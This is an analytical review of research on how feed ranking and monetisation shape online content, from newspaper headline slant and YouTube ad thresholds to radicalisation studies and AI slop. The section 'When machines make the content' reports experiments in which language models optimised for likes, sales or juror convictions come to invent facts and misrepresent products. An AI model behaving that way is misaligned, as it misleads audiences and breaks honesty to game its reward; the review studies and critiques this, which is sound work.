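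Negative headlines may also draw more clicks regardless of Facebook's ranking rule, as negative words did in Upworthy's tests. To measure how much online negativity is a response to ranking, researchers would need a platform to stop rewarding it on all subjects, for some publishers but not others.

Many people are happy to read news that suits their politics, so slant is not the same as bait either. The best evidence here that the old rule promoted unwanted posts comes from Facebook's surveys. According to Stepanov and Gupta, people in the tests said they saw less content they did not find valuable. The company was summarizing its own survey and gave no figures.

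### A model of readers, Facebook and newspapers

We can't tell from the event how much of the slant online comes from what readers want and how much comes from Facebook. Shen tries to separate the two with a model estimated from about 1.5 million Facebook posts. Shen uses views as evidence of which posts the algorithm selected, and comments and shares as evidence of how readers responded to the posts they saw.

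**Readers.** The model gives a post with slant *s* the following appeal to a reader:

$$W = u + \alpha(s-\lambda)^2 - \beta(s-\mu)^2.$$

Here λ is the slant that readers expect from the outlet, μ is the reader's own position, and *u* stands for everything else about the post. The α term rewards surprise, such as an unusually conservative headline in *The New York Times*. The β term penalises distance from the reader's own views. Shen estimates that α was 0.229 and β was 0.329 before the 2022 change, so readers engaged more with posts that surprised them and with posts that agreed with them.

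For example, a reader at −1 who sees posts from a normally neutral newspaper is about 75% more likely to comment on or share a post at −1 than a post at 0. But the model implies that her ideal post has a slant of −3.3, because as slant moves from −1 to −3.3, the gain from surprise outweighs the loss of agreement. This estimate is sensitive to the small difference between α and β. Moving each of them by one standard error in opposite directions puts her ideal between about −2.3 and −7.6.

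**The algorithm.** Facebook's software chooses posts by a similar formula, with its own weights on surprise and agreement and an additional weight, ζ, on the reader's expected benefit from being able to engage:

$$\hat W = \hat u + \hat\alpha(s-\lambda)^2 - \hat\beta(s-\mu)^2 + \zeta\log(1+e^{W}).$$

Shen estimates the algorithm's direct weights at 0.190 and 0.244, somewhat below the readers' own weights. The estimate of ζ is about 2.2, but it drops sharply after mid-2022 and becomes negative.

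**Newspapers.** For each story, an editor starts from the print headline and chooses whether to slant the post to the left, slant it to the right or leave it unchanged. Adding slant has a downside for the newspaper, which may be larger in one direction. At the *Los Angeles Times*, for instance, the downside was much larger for slanting right than for slanting left. Posts also change what readers expect from the newspaper in the future, so editors have to consider later effects. Shen finds that all the newspapers valued views, but that comments and shares had no detectable additional value to them.

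Shen keeps the calculation manageable by assuming that each newspaper responds to overall conditions on Facebook rather than to individual rivals. This assumption is reasonable when no outlet dominates the feed, but it leaves out the copying between creators that spreads successful formats.

### The factor of three and the 90%

Shen reports that Facebook amplified readers' taste for slant by a factor of nearly three. About one of that comes from the algorithm's direct weights, which are roughly as large as the readers' own, and about two comes from ζ.

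The second part of that sum looks wrong. A one-point rise in a post's appeal to the reader raises the formula's last term by ζ times the chance that she engages. In the weeks before the announcement, that chance was about 0.34% per view, so the rise is about 0.008, not 2.2. With this correction, the algorithm's total weights on surprise and agreement come to about 0.19 and 0.25, slightly less than the readers' own weights. The factor of three would hold only if readers engaged with almost every post they saw.

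Shen also simulates how the newspapers would adjust if parts of the algorithm were removed. The results suggest that ζ matters much less than the factor of three implies.

| Change to the simulated algorithm | Reduction in removable slant |
|---|---|
| No direct weight on surprise or agreement | 90% |
| No weight on readers' engagement | 16% |
| Neither | 100% |

If ζ supplied two-thirds of the amplification, removing it should have a larger effect than this. The first two reductions add up to more than 100% because the two parts of the algorithm overlap.

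Shen's percentages are shares of removable slant, the part of the slant added online that would disappear if neither readers nor the algorithm responded to slant. Some added slant would remain even then, because the newspapers' choices in the model are partly random. The share of all added slant that could be eliminated must therefore be smaller than the roughly 90% stated in the abstract. How much smaller is unknown, because Shen doesn't report the size of the removable part.

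The 100% in the last row follows almost automatically from the finding that newspapers care only about views, because they have no reason to add slant once it has no effect on views.

It is also unclear how much of the 90% is due to the algorithm. The model estimates readers' preferences only from their comments and shares. If people spend longer on posts they agree with but rarely comment on them, and Facebook's software has learned to show them more such posts, the model would attribute the readers' preference for agreement to the algorithm. Newspapers' followers may also lean the same way as the newspaper. Shen acknowledges that the algorithm's weights could be errors in learning to predict engagement, but they could equally reflect behaviour missing from the data.

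The December 2025 draft is unpublished and may still change. Its most useful contribution may be the paired headlines, which let researchers compare what the same newsroom does for two audiences. The estimate that readers account for only a small part of added slant depends on too many modelling choices to apply to other creators.

### Ten minutes on YouTube

*Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2021) studies a change in how YouTube creators could earn money, which makes it easier to separate their response from changes in ranking. Creators could place only one advertising break in a video shorter than ten minutes, but as many as they liked in a video of ten minutes or more. Few creators knew this until November 2015, when YouTube introduced a tool that always showed the option to add extra breaks.

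Kerkhof collected data on 15,877 German channels whose typical video was shorter than ten minutes before the tool appeared. The data cover about 1.35 million videos from January 2013 to January 2017. Her main analysis covers the 10,599 channels that carried advertising. In 2,513 of these, the share of videos lasting between ten and fourteen minutes rose by at least five percentage points after November 2015. She compared these channels with the other 8,086.

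She asked whether more room for advertising pushes creators towards popular subjects. She counted a video as mainstream if at least one of its keywords was among the 1% that attracted the most views in its category that month. In science and technology in April 2015, for example, the top keywords included "diy" and "homemade". About 45% of videos were mainstream by this definition.

A simple comparison of the two groups shows no effect. But creators chose whether to make longer videos, and those most interested in money may also have been the most inclined to chase popular subjects, which could hide a move away from the mainstream.

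Kerkhof therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects whether creators take up an option but does not otherwise affect the outcome. Her instrument was the typical length of a channel's videos before November 2015. A creator who made eight-minute videos could reach ten minutes more easily than one who made four-minute videos, and neither had chosen their usual length with the threshold in mind.

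Each extra minute of earlier length made a channel about 2.9 percentage points more likely to join the group that lengthened its videos. It also lowered the probability of a mainstream video by about 0.6 points. If earlier length affected subjects only by making it easier to cross the threshold, the effect of crossing it is

$$\frac{-0.6}{2.9} \approx -0.21,$$

or a fall of about 20 percentage points. This is close to half of the starting level. It applies to creators who crossed because the threshold was near, and says little about those who would have crossed from any distance or never.

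Because the simple comparison finds no effect, the whole result depends on the instrument. Channels with longer videos might have been moving towards niche subjects anyway. Kerkhof's month-by-month check found no clear trend before November 2015 but a growing decline afterwards, which makes a steady shift unlikely. The check can't rule out some other change in late 2015 that affected eight-minute channels differently from four-minute ones. Kerkhof (2024), the version published in *The Economic Journal*, reaches the same main conclusion.

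### Why money led away from the mainstream

Kerkhof explains the result by treating advertising like a price. If many channels offer make-up tutorials and one of them adds three more ad breaks, viewers can easily switch to another. They have fewer alternatives if the channel covers something unusual, so a creator who wants to show more advertising has a reason to move to a niche.

Other findings fit this explanation. The channels also became about 20 points less likely to use the keywords used by the most creators, which aren't quite the same as the keywords with the most views. Their comments came from a more stable group of people. The effect appeared only among channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, which had more to gain from extra advertising. Music and comedy channels hardly took part, presumably because a song or a joke is hard to stretch to ten minutes.

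The creators uploaded about two more videos a month, while the number of mainstream videos fell only slightly, so most of the change came from additional videos on less popular topics. The average number of keywords per video stayed nearly the same, which makes it less likely that creators only dropped some keywords. Still, Kerkhof's measure can't distinguish a new subject from a new description of an old one.

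YouTube as a whole also did not clearly become less concentrated. The number of different keywords used by the channels in the sample rose by 44%, but videos were still spread about as unevenly among them. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every keyword appears in the same number of videos and approaches 1 when a few keywords dominate, went from 0.800 to 0.806. Among all German channels, it rose from 0.848 to 0.862. These comparisons have no control group, and many new channels joined during the period.

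A different payment rule seems to have had the opposite effect. Kerkhof cites a study by Sun and Zhu (2013) of a Chinese platform that began sharing advertising revenue with bloggers, who then wrote more about popular subjects. The ads beside their posts were unobtrusive and gave readers little reason to leave, so bloggers could pursue the largest audience without losing it to a rival. Creators changed their subjects for money in both cases, but whether they became more alike depended on how much the advertising annoyed people.

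### Longer videos, lower ratings, more views

Creators responded to the threshold by changing the lengths of their videos. Before November 2015, the distribution of lengths showed nothing unusual at ten minutes. Afterwards, channels that had been close to the threshold produced a cluster of videos just over it. In a random sample of 500 channels with advertising, the average number of ad breaks in videos of at least ten minutes rose from 0.86 to 1.04, and the highest number in any one video rose from 23 to 52.

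Viewers appear to have liked the videos less. Using the same instrument, Kerkhof estimates that the option to show more advertising cut likes as a share of all likes and dislikes by about 4 percentage points, from a baseline of 91%. Perhaps creators padded eight minutes of material to fill ten, which could count as bait. But viewers may also have clicked "dislike" because of the advertisements, even if the videos were no worse. The ratings alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and a dislike is at best a rough sign of regret.

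Views rose at the same time. The estimated increase is large, but it shrinks by about a third and becomes uncertain when the analysis allows each channel its own trend. More people may have wanted to watch the new videos. Kerkhof also points out that YouTube keeps a share of the advertising revenue, so it has an incentive to recommend videos with more ad breaks. If YouTube did recommend them more, creators who crossed the threshold gained reach as well as income, and some of their apparent response to pay may have been a response to ranking.

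## Does production lead viewing or follow it

Kerkhof could date the change in creators' incentives to November 2015. Usually there is no such date, and creators and viewers influence each other from week to week. Researchers can still ask whether production or viewing changed first. Creators may be leading their audience if angry videos multiply before people start watching more of them, or following it if the viewing changes first. Much of the debate has been about politics on YouTube.

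### Willing viewers and cheap video

By 2019, many journalists and some scholars believed that YouTube's recommender was turning viewers towards the far right because it had learned that extreme videos keep people watching. Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, suggested instead that the audience may already have existed, for instance among young men without steady work or much company, but that the media had offered it little that matched its views. YouTube then made such programmes very cheap to produce. Television needs writers, editors and camera crews, whereas one person with a webcam can make an hour of political video in an hour. Fans can also pay a host directly, and Jordan Peterson at one point made more than $33,000 a month from donations.

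The recommender matters in this account too, because it helps viewers find obscure channels, but Munger and Phillips doubt that it changed what those viewers wanted.

Munger and Phillips compared uploads and views for 35 right-wing channels, which they sorted into three groups, from mainstream conservatives to open white nationalists. Views of the two more extreme groups rose until mid-2017 and then fell steeply, although those channels were uploading more than before. Views of the mainstream conservative channels kept rising or levelled off. YouTube began demoting far-right videos only in January 2019, so this policy did not start the decline. Munger and Phillips hypothesize that many viewers had put up with extreme channels while there were few conservative ones, and left when they had more choice.

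The decline may look steeper than it was. Each video's view count is its total up to May 2020, so a video from 2016 had more than two years to collect views before the demotion, while one from November 2018 had about two months. Political videos probably get most of their views early, so this difference is unlikely to explain the whole decline. If the decline is real, producing more extreme videos was not enough to make people watch them.

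### Automated accounts that follow recommendations

A 2020 audit of the recommender, led by Manoel Horta Ribeiro, found that many people who commented on far-right videos had earlier commented on milder channels, and that recommendations could lead to extreme channels. Munger and Phillips accepted the finding about comments but thought it did not establish a "radicalization pipeline". Horta Ribeiro (2019), responding to a draft of their paper, called the criticism interesting and agreed that it touched on a key issue.

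According to the research review in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2025), later studies mostly favoured viewers' own preferences as an explanation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) used browsing records to show that most viewers of extreme videos reached them directly or through links on other sites. Chen and colleagues (2023) reported that such viewing was concentrated among people who already felt strong racial or gender resentment.

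In 2024, Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared real users with automated accounts. Each automated account first watched what a real person had watched, so that YouTube would treat the two alike. It then watched only what YouTube recommended, while the person's record showed what they chose. If the person went on to watch more partisan videos than the account did, recommendations couldn't explain the extra ones. The researchers attributed most of what people saw after 2019 to their preferences and found that recommendations rarely explain why people watch extreme videos. One of the researchers, Horta Ribeiro, had previously found paths to such videos.

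These results describe earlier versions of YouTube. By 2019 the company had begun demoting extreme videos, so an audit of the later recommender can't rule out the problems people complained about in 2018. Like feed experiments, automated accounts can't show whether creators made their videos more extreme because YouTube rewarded it, since the person and the account choose from the same supply of videos.

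### Audience capture

A creator may drift towards whatever the audience rewards, a process called audience capture. For example, a host who covers many subjects may start attacking one politician more often because those attacks bring him the most views and donations. Munger (2024) argues in *The YouTube Apparatus* that creators and audiences radicalise each other in this way, and thinks "Creations" would be a more accurate name for creators. YouTube gives creators a running count of views, likes and comments, and independent creators have no editor or employer to restrain them.

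Munger's data cover 1.4 million videos from 2,205 political channels over more than 15 years. Independent right-wing channels began producing many more videos in 2016, but their views did not grow until much later. This fits poorly with his claim that demand creates its own supply. Perhaps the newcomers expected an audience because they had seen Donald Trump's popularity or a rival's success. They may also have cared more about politics than about views. The number of new right-leaning independent channels rose most in 2013, after Barack Obama's re-election, and the number of left-leaning ones rose most in 2011, after large Republican gains in Congress. If people start channels when their side has just lost, neither the recommender nor an existing audience has to be the main reason.

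The data can't show audience capture, such as a creator moving to the right to follow his audience, because Munger and Phillips gave each channel a single political label based on its most recent videos. Dave Rubin, for example, moved from the centre to the right, but he is counted as right-wing for the whole period.

A better test would follow individual channels. In *Social Data Research Fellowship*, Munger proposed checking whether viewers' comments on a channel's earlier videos predict what its later videos contain. He pointed out that the answer affects what a platform should do. If most extremist videos come from committed ideologues, the platform would have to demote or ban those creators, but if most come from people who want money, it could stop paying for the videos.

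Some political creators apparently just want money. Miwa and Sasahara (2026), in *YouTube Clips and Broad but Shallow Attention to Candidates*, studied 44,331 videos about the nine leading candidates in Tokyo's 2024 election for governor. Shinji Ishimaru, a former small-city mayor, came second. Videos mentioning him had about 990 million views, more than twice as many as videos mentioning any other candidate. Clips that other people had cut from existing footage accounted for about 425 million of those views. According to press reports, the owners of channels devoted to such clips wanted revenue rather than political influence, and some earned several million yen a month.

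The clips may have made Ishimaru popular, or their makers may have noticed that he already was. Miwa and Sasahara collected the view counts almost a year after the election, so the totals can't show which came first. Clips drew 26% fewer comments than other videos with the same number of views. The comment-based test that Munger proposed would therefore miss much of what this audience wanted.

### Fifty-two people who became more extreme

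Chandio and Nithyanand tried to observe both sides at once. They surveyed 1,100 American adults from a YouGov panel in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained records of what these people watched on YouTube in between. Each participant answered questions about two of five issues: race, abortion, immigration, vaccines and climate change. They rated statements on a seven-point scale, such as that they would support an organisation that fought for their beliefs about abortion even if it sometimes broke the law.

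For each person, the researchers took the larger of the two changes in score. These changes averaged 0.47 points, with a standard deviation of 0.98. The researchers classed anyone who rose by more than 1.45 points as more extreme and anyone between −0.51 and 1.45 as unchanged. After they excluded people with fewer than 50 recorded videos, 52 people remained in the more extreme group and 286 in the unchanged group.

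This method probably puts some people in the wrong group. Survey answers vary from year to year even when opinions don't, and the larger of two random changes is positive on average. The average change on individual issues was only 0.06 to 0.13 points. The method also counts someone whose score rose by 1.4 points as unchanged.

The more extreme group watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. Chandio and Nithyanand tested these differences by drawing videos at random from people's histories many thousands of times and treating each draw as a separate observation. With so many draws, even a difference of 0.2% comes out as statistically significant. But the histories came from only 52 people, and a few of them could have produced the whole difference.

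Unexpectedly, angry language in the videos watched by people who became more extreme fell by more than a quarter between the first three months of the year and the last, while it rose by about 11% for people who did not change. People were therefore not becoming more extreme while watching increasingly angry videos, though videos from early in the year may have had a delayed effect.

### Angry channels or news channels?

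The largest difference was between channels. The 34 channels that the more extreme group favoured used 39.8% more angry language than 203 other channels. However, 70% of the favoured channels were in YouTube's news and politics category, compared with 34% of the others. The favoured channels included CNN, MSNBC, Fox and *The Ben Shapiro Show*, while the others included *The Kelly Clarkson Show* and a channel called *Fail Army*. Much of the 39.8% may therefore be the difference between news and entertainment. The measure of anger counted words from a list, so it may score a sober report on a war as angry because it mentions killing.

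A channel could also count as "favoured" by the more extreme group even if it was just as popular in the unchanged group. Chandio and Nithyanand divided a channel's views per viewer within the more extreme group by that group's average across all channels, and counted the channel as favoured if the result was above 1.5. If the average is 20 views per viewer and a news channel gets 40, the channel scores 2, but it might also score 2 in the unchanged group.

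### Which moved first?

To see whether production or viewing moved first, Chandio and Nithyanand used Granger tests, which check whether one series of figures helps to predict another. For example, you could forecast how angry Thursday's viewing will be from how angry viewing was on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. If adding how angry the channels' new videos were on those three days reliably improves the forecast, production is said to "Granger-cause" viewing. Running the test in the other direction shows whether past viewing improves a forecast of production.

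They ran both tests for six kinds of language in each group, for a total of 24 tests. "Power" means language about control and influence, and "out-group" means language that marks other people as "them". The table gives the number of past days used for each statistically significant result.

| Language | More extreme: production predicts viewing | More extreme: viewing predicts production | Unchanged: production predicts viewing | Unchanged: viewing predicts production |
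|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3 days | 3 days | No | No |
| Power | 5 days | No | No | No |
| Out-group | 5 days | No | No | 5 days |
| Negative tone | No | No | No | 5 days |
| Grievance | No | No | No | No |
| In-group | No | No | No | No |

Chandio and Nithyanand conclude that production mainly drives demand in the more extreme group. The exception is anger, where production and demand influence each other, which they connect with audience capture. In the unchanged group, they think demand drives production.

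### Does production dominate?

Only six of the 24 results are significant, three in each direction. The evidence that production leads viewing comes from the more extreme group, where three of the four significant results point that way. If four significant results were distributed at random among that group's 12 tests, the split would be at least that uneven about 55% of the time.

Some of the six significant results may be false positives. Even if no series predicted any other, 24 tests at the usual 5% level would yield 1.2 significant results on average. For each test, Chandio and Nithyanand also report the result from whichever number of past days gave the lowest p-value. If they tried one to five days, and the five attempts were independent, each test would have a 23% chance of a false positive, so the table would contain about 5.4 on average. The attempts overlap a good deal, so the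 expected number is somewhere between 1.2 and 5.4. A standard correction for 24 tests would require a p-value of about 0.002 or less, and with a year of daily figures only the out-group result in the more extreme group comes close.

The researchers also say that, for anger, viewers seem to influence creators more strongly than creators influence viewers. But the two test statistics, 3.38 and 3.20, are nearly equal, and neither measures the size of an effect.

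Shared news may explain much of the rest. In the third quarter of the study, around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, angry language in new videos rose 71% on the channels the more extreme group favoured and 49% on the others. A news channel covers an invasion on the day it happens, but a viewer who catches up at the weekend watches the angrier videos two or three days later. Production then predicts her viewing even if the channel had no influence on what she chose to watch.

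This explanation is more likely because Chandio and Nithyanand removed videos that appeared in both series, so that the two would not match just by containing the same items. Their paper describes this step in two ways, but under either one, participants can't have been watching the videos used to predict their viewing. Any remaining link must come from other videos or from events that affected everyone.

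Any influence of viewing on production must also be indirect, since CNN doesn't adjust its programmes to 52 panel members. At most, they represent the much larger audience that CNN does respond to, and 52 people are a small sample. Chandio and Nithyanand acknowledge that Granger tests don't establish causes. Their results are compatible with creators leading, viewers leading, or both reacting to the same war.

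### Two decades of headlines

Over a longer period, individual news events should matter less. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) analysed about 40 million English-language headlines. About nine million came from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Times of India* and ABC News in Australia, starting around 2000. Another 30 million came from news sites in 20 countries, starting in 2010.

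Headlines lengthened by roughly a quarter of a word a year, or about five words over two decades. They increasingly contained verbs, pronouns and question words such as "why", and became more negative and less positive. In 2000, about half of the headlines in *The New York Times* were noun phrases, like "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers". That format became much rarer, and full sentences became more common at some outlets. On many of these features, news headlines became more like Upworthy's and less like the titles of scientific papers. The negative trend did not extend to those titles, which became more positive over the same years.

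Changes in the mix of outlets can't explain these trends. They appeared within the large newspapers, and they also held in the wider collection when Nickl and colleagues kept only outlets with at least 500 headlines every year. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets moved in broadly the same direction, though full sentences and negative headlines increased more on the right. More and less reliable outlets changed by similar amounts, but the comparison left out the least reliable ones. The ABC data are weaker than the rest because the headlines may be reconstructions from web addresses.

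Changes in the news also don't explain most of the features well. The same trends appeared in separate sections of *The New York Times*, such as sport and world news, and it is hard to see why events would require more pronouns. Events could explain the more negative tone, since the period included wars, a financial crisis and a pandemic. Nickl and colleagues did not check whether the articles also became more negative. But Shen found that newspapers give the same article a more negative headline online than in print, which suggests that events are not the only reason.

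That leaves adaptation, but headline writers could have been adapting to several things. One is the move online, since websites mostly lack the printed page's limit on headline length. Articles in *The New York Times* also got longer, which fits the loss of space limits better than competition for clicks. Competition doesn't obviously make titles longer either, because the titles of English novels became shorter in the 18th and 19th centuries as the market became more crowded.

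Imitation may explain much of the change in headline style. Nickl and colleagues cite an experiment in which journalists who rewrote headlines for the web made them longer, though length had no effect on clicks. The features that Gligorić and colleagues tested, several of which Nickl's team also studied, barely predicted which of two Upworthy headlines would get more clicks. Small advantages can accumulate over 20 years of selection, but writers may also copy a style because they have come to associate it with the internet.

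The recommender's part is harder still to isolate, because Nickl and colleagues fitted a single trend to each feature over the whole period. If ranking was the main cause, the trend should change when platforms changed what they rewarded. For example, Upworthy's headlines spread widely on Facebook in 2013, and the site declined after Facebook gave less weight to clicks. Pronouns and question words should therefore have spread faster through other outlets before that change than after it, with the largest difference at outlets that depended on Facebook for readers.

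### Order and blame

The order of events can rule out a cause that came too late, but it is much less useful for identifying the right one, partly because people act on what they expect. A host who expects his viewers to be furious about a verdict may record an angry video the night before. Production then comes before demand, even though he made the video because he expected that demand. Viewers can also appear to lead when they are following a habit they formed watching last year's videos.

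A comparison of production with viewing also leaves out the recommender. Suppose YouTube starts promoting angry videos on Monday, people watch more of them on Tuesday, and creators notice and make more by Friday. A Granger test would show that viewing leads production, so the audience would seem responsible. If creators had instead heard about the change a week early and prepared for it, production would lead and creators would seem responsible, though the platform prompted the change in both cases.

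Cases where something unrelated to demand interrupts production, such as a host falling ill for a month, would help answer this question. If his regular viewers switch to another angry channel, they were probably looking for anger and would have found it without him. If they watch calmer videos until he returns, his videos were adding anger they did not otherwise seek. Researchers with viewing records like YouGov's could look for such absences across many channels and separate viewers who searched for a replacement from those who watched whatever YouTube recommended next.

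## When machines make the content

Human creators always have some motive, as when a host records angry videos for money, influence or the pleasure of ranting, so their work can't show whether the search for audience weaknesses needs a motive. Researchers can test this with language models, the software that writes the text in products such as ChatGPT. They can reward a model for whatever an audience picks, without telling it to deceive or provoke anyone, and then examine what it writes.

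### Rewarding whatever wins

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items. El and Zou told the models to be persuasive but also honest. For example, the news posts were meant to get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts".

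The audience was simulated too, with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, playing 20 characters from a dataset of film dialogue, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two versions of a message, wrote some thoughts, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.

El and Zou compared two training methods. The first, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model to write more like the version most characters preferred and discards the other, much as a creator repeats her hits. The second, which they call text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each character thought of both versions, which is closer to a creator reading the comments as well as the view count.

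The trained models then competed against their untrained versions for the same audience.

| Contests won by the trained model | Qwen, winners only | Qwen, with comments | Llama, winners only | Llama, with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

The paper's abstract describes the best social media result as a 7.5% boost in engagement. This means the trained model won 57.5% of contests, when two equal models would each be expected to win 50%. That isn't the same as getting 7.5% more likes.

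Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked every message for harmful features. The next table gives the share of messages it flagged.

| Feature | Qwen: untrained | Winners only | With comments | Llama: untrained | Winners only | With comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populism (elections) | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
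| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Training raised the rate in 18 of the 20 comparisons, although nobody had asked for these features and the instructions discouraged some of them.

### Small numbers behind large percentages

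The most striking figure in the abstract, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose flagged posts rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. That rise is too large to put down to chance, but Llama's flagged posts fell from about 80 to 57 while it also won more contests. In sales, Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation amounts to roughly five more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Even if that rise is real, it came with almost no gain in sales.

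The abstract also combines results from different training runs. Its 6.3% gain in sales comes from the Llama model trained only on winners, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from the one trained with comments. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

A message counts as disinformation here only if GPT-4o judged that it contained a number or quantitative claim missing from the source. This definition covers one trained model's statement that a bombing in Quetta had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78, but not an invented quotation without a number. El and Zou compared each of the five checks with human judgement on only 20 examples, too few to show how often GPT-4o wrongly flags features this rare.

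The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests in every case, and misrepresentation and populism still rose. On social media, however, disinformation rose in only one of the four cases and fell in the other three. Neither audience saw the original articles, so the characters could not tell whether 80 deaths or 78 was correct. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognise an invented claim and penalise it.

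Human readers judged only the sales pitches. Thirty-eight people compared pitches that Llama wrote before and after training, and preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). The simulated shoppers had preferred it 55.9% of the time, so they predicted human taste well on this task. Nobody asked the readers whether they would feel misled once the product arrived.

An audience's choices can therefore push a model towards making false claims that nobody requested. The experiment doesn't establish that this usually happens on social media, where the results conflict.

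### Prosecutors and Reddit votes

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test in which false claims are easier to identify. Language models play prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. After each of three exchanges, another model playing a juror reports how likely it is to convict. The prosecutor's reward is the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

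Before training, the smaller of the two main models raised a sceptical juror's probability of conviction from 10% to an average of 59%. After 100 training steps, it raised it to 96%. The number of invented claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. This effect is much stronger than the one El and Zou found, perhaps because the training ran for many rounds and rewarded the size of each success.

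Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether claims the models had invented were true. As training continued, the models became worse at recognising these claims as false. Some of the false claims therefore seem to be errors rather than lies. If so, selecting for persuasion can produce falsehoods without anything like an intention to deceive.

Honest techniques such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's opinion, but the reward did not distinguish them from making things up. The best remedy the researchers tried combined instructions about acceptable techniques, honest examples and a penalty for misconduct. One weakness of the study is that the same model played the juror and counted the false claims.

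Both experiments used artificial audiences, whereas Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, used votes by real people. They trained a small model on about 400,000 Reddit comments to predict which ones would do well, then used its predictions as the reward for training six other models. Those models became less truthful in every condition, even when trained on ordinary chats without any Reddit comments. Toxic language mostly fell in the models trained on ordinary chats, but in those trained on Reddit it rose about as often as it fell. Popularity on Reddit therefore seems to conflict with accuracy more consistently than with politeness. But the predictor was right only about 71% of the time, so the models may partly have learned its mistakes.

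Machine-written content can also attract attention harmlessly. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written by language models drew 0.20 standard deviations more engagement than appeals written by people.

These experiments show that a writer can drift towards falsehood without any motive of its own, but in all of them people chose the goal, such as maximising likes or convictions.

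### How much machine-made video people see

Outside the laboratory, someone usually runs the channel and hopes to earn money from it. In *AI-created videos are flooding YouTube, experts say*, Bharadia (2025) reported a *Guardian* analysis that found nine of the 100 fastest-growing YouTube channels in July 2025 showed only AI-generated videos. The count excludes channels that mix AI with filmed material, and fast-growing channels may account for little of what people watch.

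Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025, covers more channels. "Slop" is the usual insult for careless, mass-produced AI content. Kapwing checked the 100 top trending channels in each country, about 15,000 in total, and classed 278 of them (1.9%) as AI slop. According to the Daily Dot, those 278 channels had a total of 63 billion views and earned an estimated $117 million a year. The earnings are guesses based on views and an average rate, and some of the channels may not carry advertising.

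Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts in its feed. Of these, 104 (21%) were AI-generated, though none of the first 16 were. The sample comes from a single account, and one opened on another day or in another country might receive a very different mix. Kapwing sells video-editing tools, so it gains from publicity about online video.

The 1.9% counts channels and the 21% counts videos, and an AI channel can upload far more videos than one run by hand. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the recommender favours AI videos. Kapwing itself says that only Google could tell whether the 21% reflects YouTube's algorithm or the number of uploads.

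Instagram and TikTok also have plenty of AI-generated material. The research group AI Forensics found it in about a quarter of the top search results for common hashtags on the two platforms, in a June 2025 audit cited in *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). People's feeds may contain more or less of it than search results do.

### When another version costs almost nothing

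Cheaper production makes riskier ideas worth trying. Suppose a hit earns $1,000 and every other video earns nothing. If a video costs $200 to make, a format is worth trying only if it has at least a one-in-five chance of success. If a video costs $1, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough. Creators can then afford to try ideas that will almost certainly fail, and can switch to a very different format without waiting for a rival to prove that it works.

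Some of these ideas succeed. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes a one-minute AI video with 186.5 million views, in which a cat leaves her poor ginger partner for a rich white cat with a luxury car. The Decoder cites the journalist Max Read, who found that most slop producers live in middle-income countries such as India, Kenya and Ukraine, where YouTube can pay more than the median wage.

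Testing still uses up viewers' attention, though. As with headlines, finding the best of a hundred versions takes a large audience, and those viewers have to sit through the failures. A simulated audience like El and Zou's could reduce the number of failures they see, because a creator could discard most versions before publishing anything. That would work only as far as the simulation matches real people. El and Zou have shown such a match for product descriptions, but not for posts or videos.

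Copying becomes faster too. The Indian channel Bandar Apna Dost, the most viewed slop channel in Kapwing's ranking, has over 500 videos. Most show a realistic monkey in human situations, and many repeat the same set-up. 404 Media describes AI-generated history videos, most of them more than three hours long, that compete with the work of historians who may spend months on research. One channel livestreamed such material around the clock for weeks. A rival can imitate a successful new format of this kind in an afternoon, while copying one of MrBeast's stunts requires a crew and heavy equipment such as a crane.

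Shame and fear for their reputation keep some human creators from using bait, but these restrain people less when they run a channel anonymously. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of more than two dozen channels with synthetic newsreaders and made-up headlines about the war in Ukraine. In January 2026, one of them, Expert News, falsely reported that a port in Mykolaiv had been completely destroyed. A war correspondent who did this could lose her career, but if the network's owners lost a channel, they could open another.

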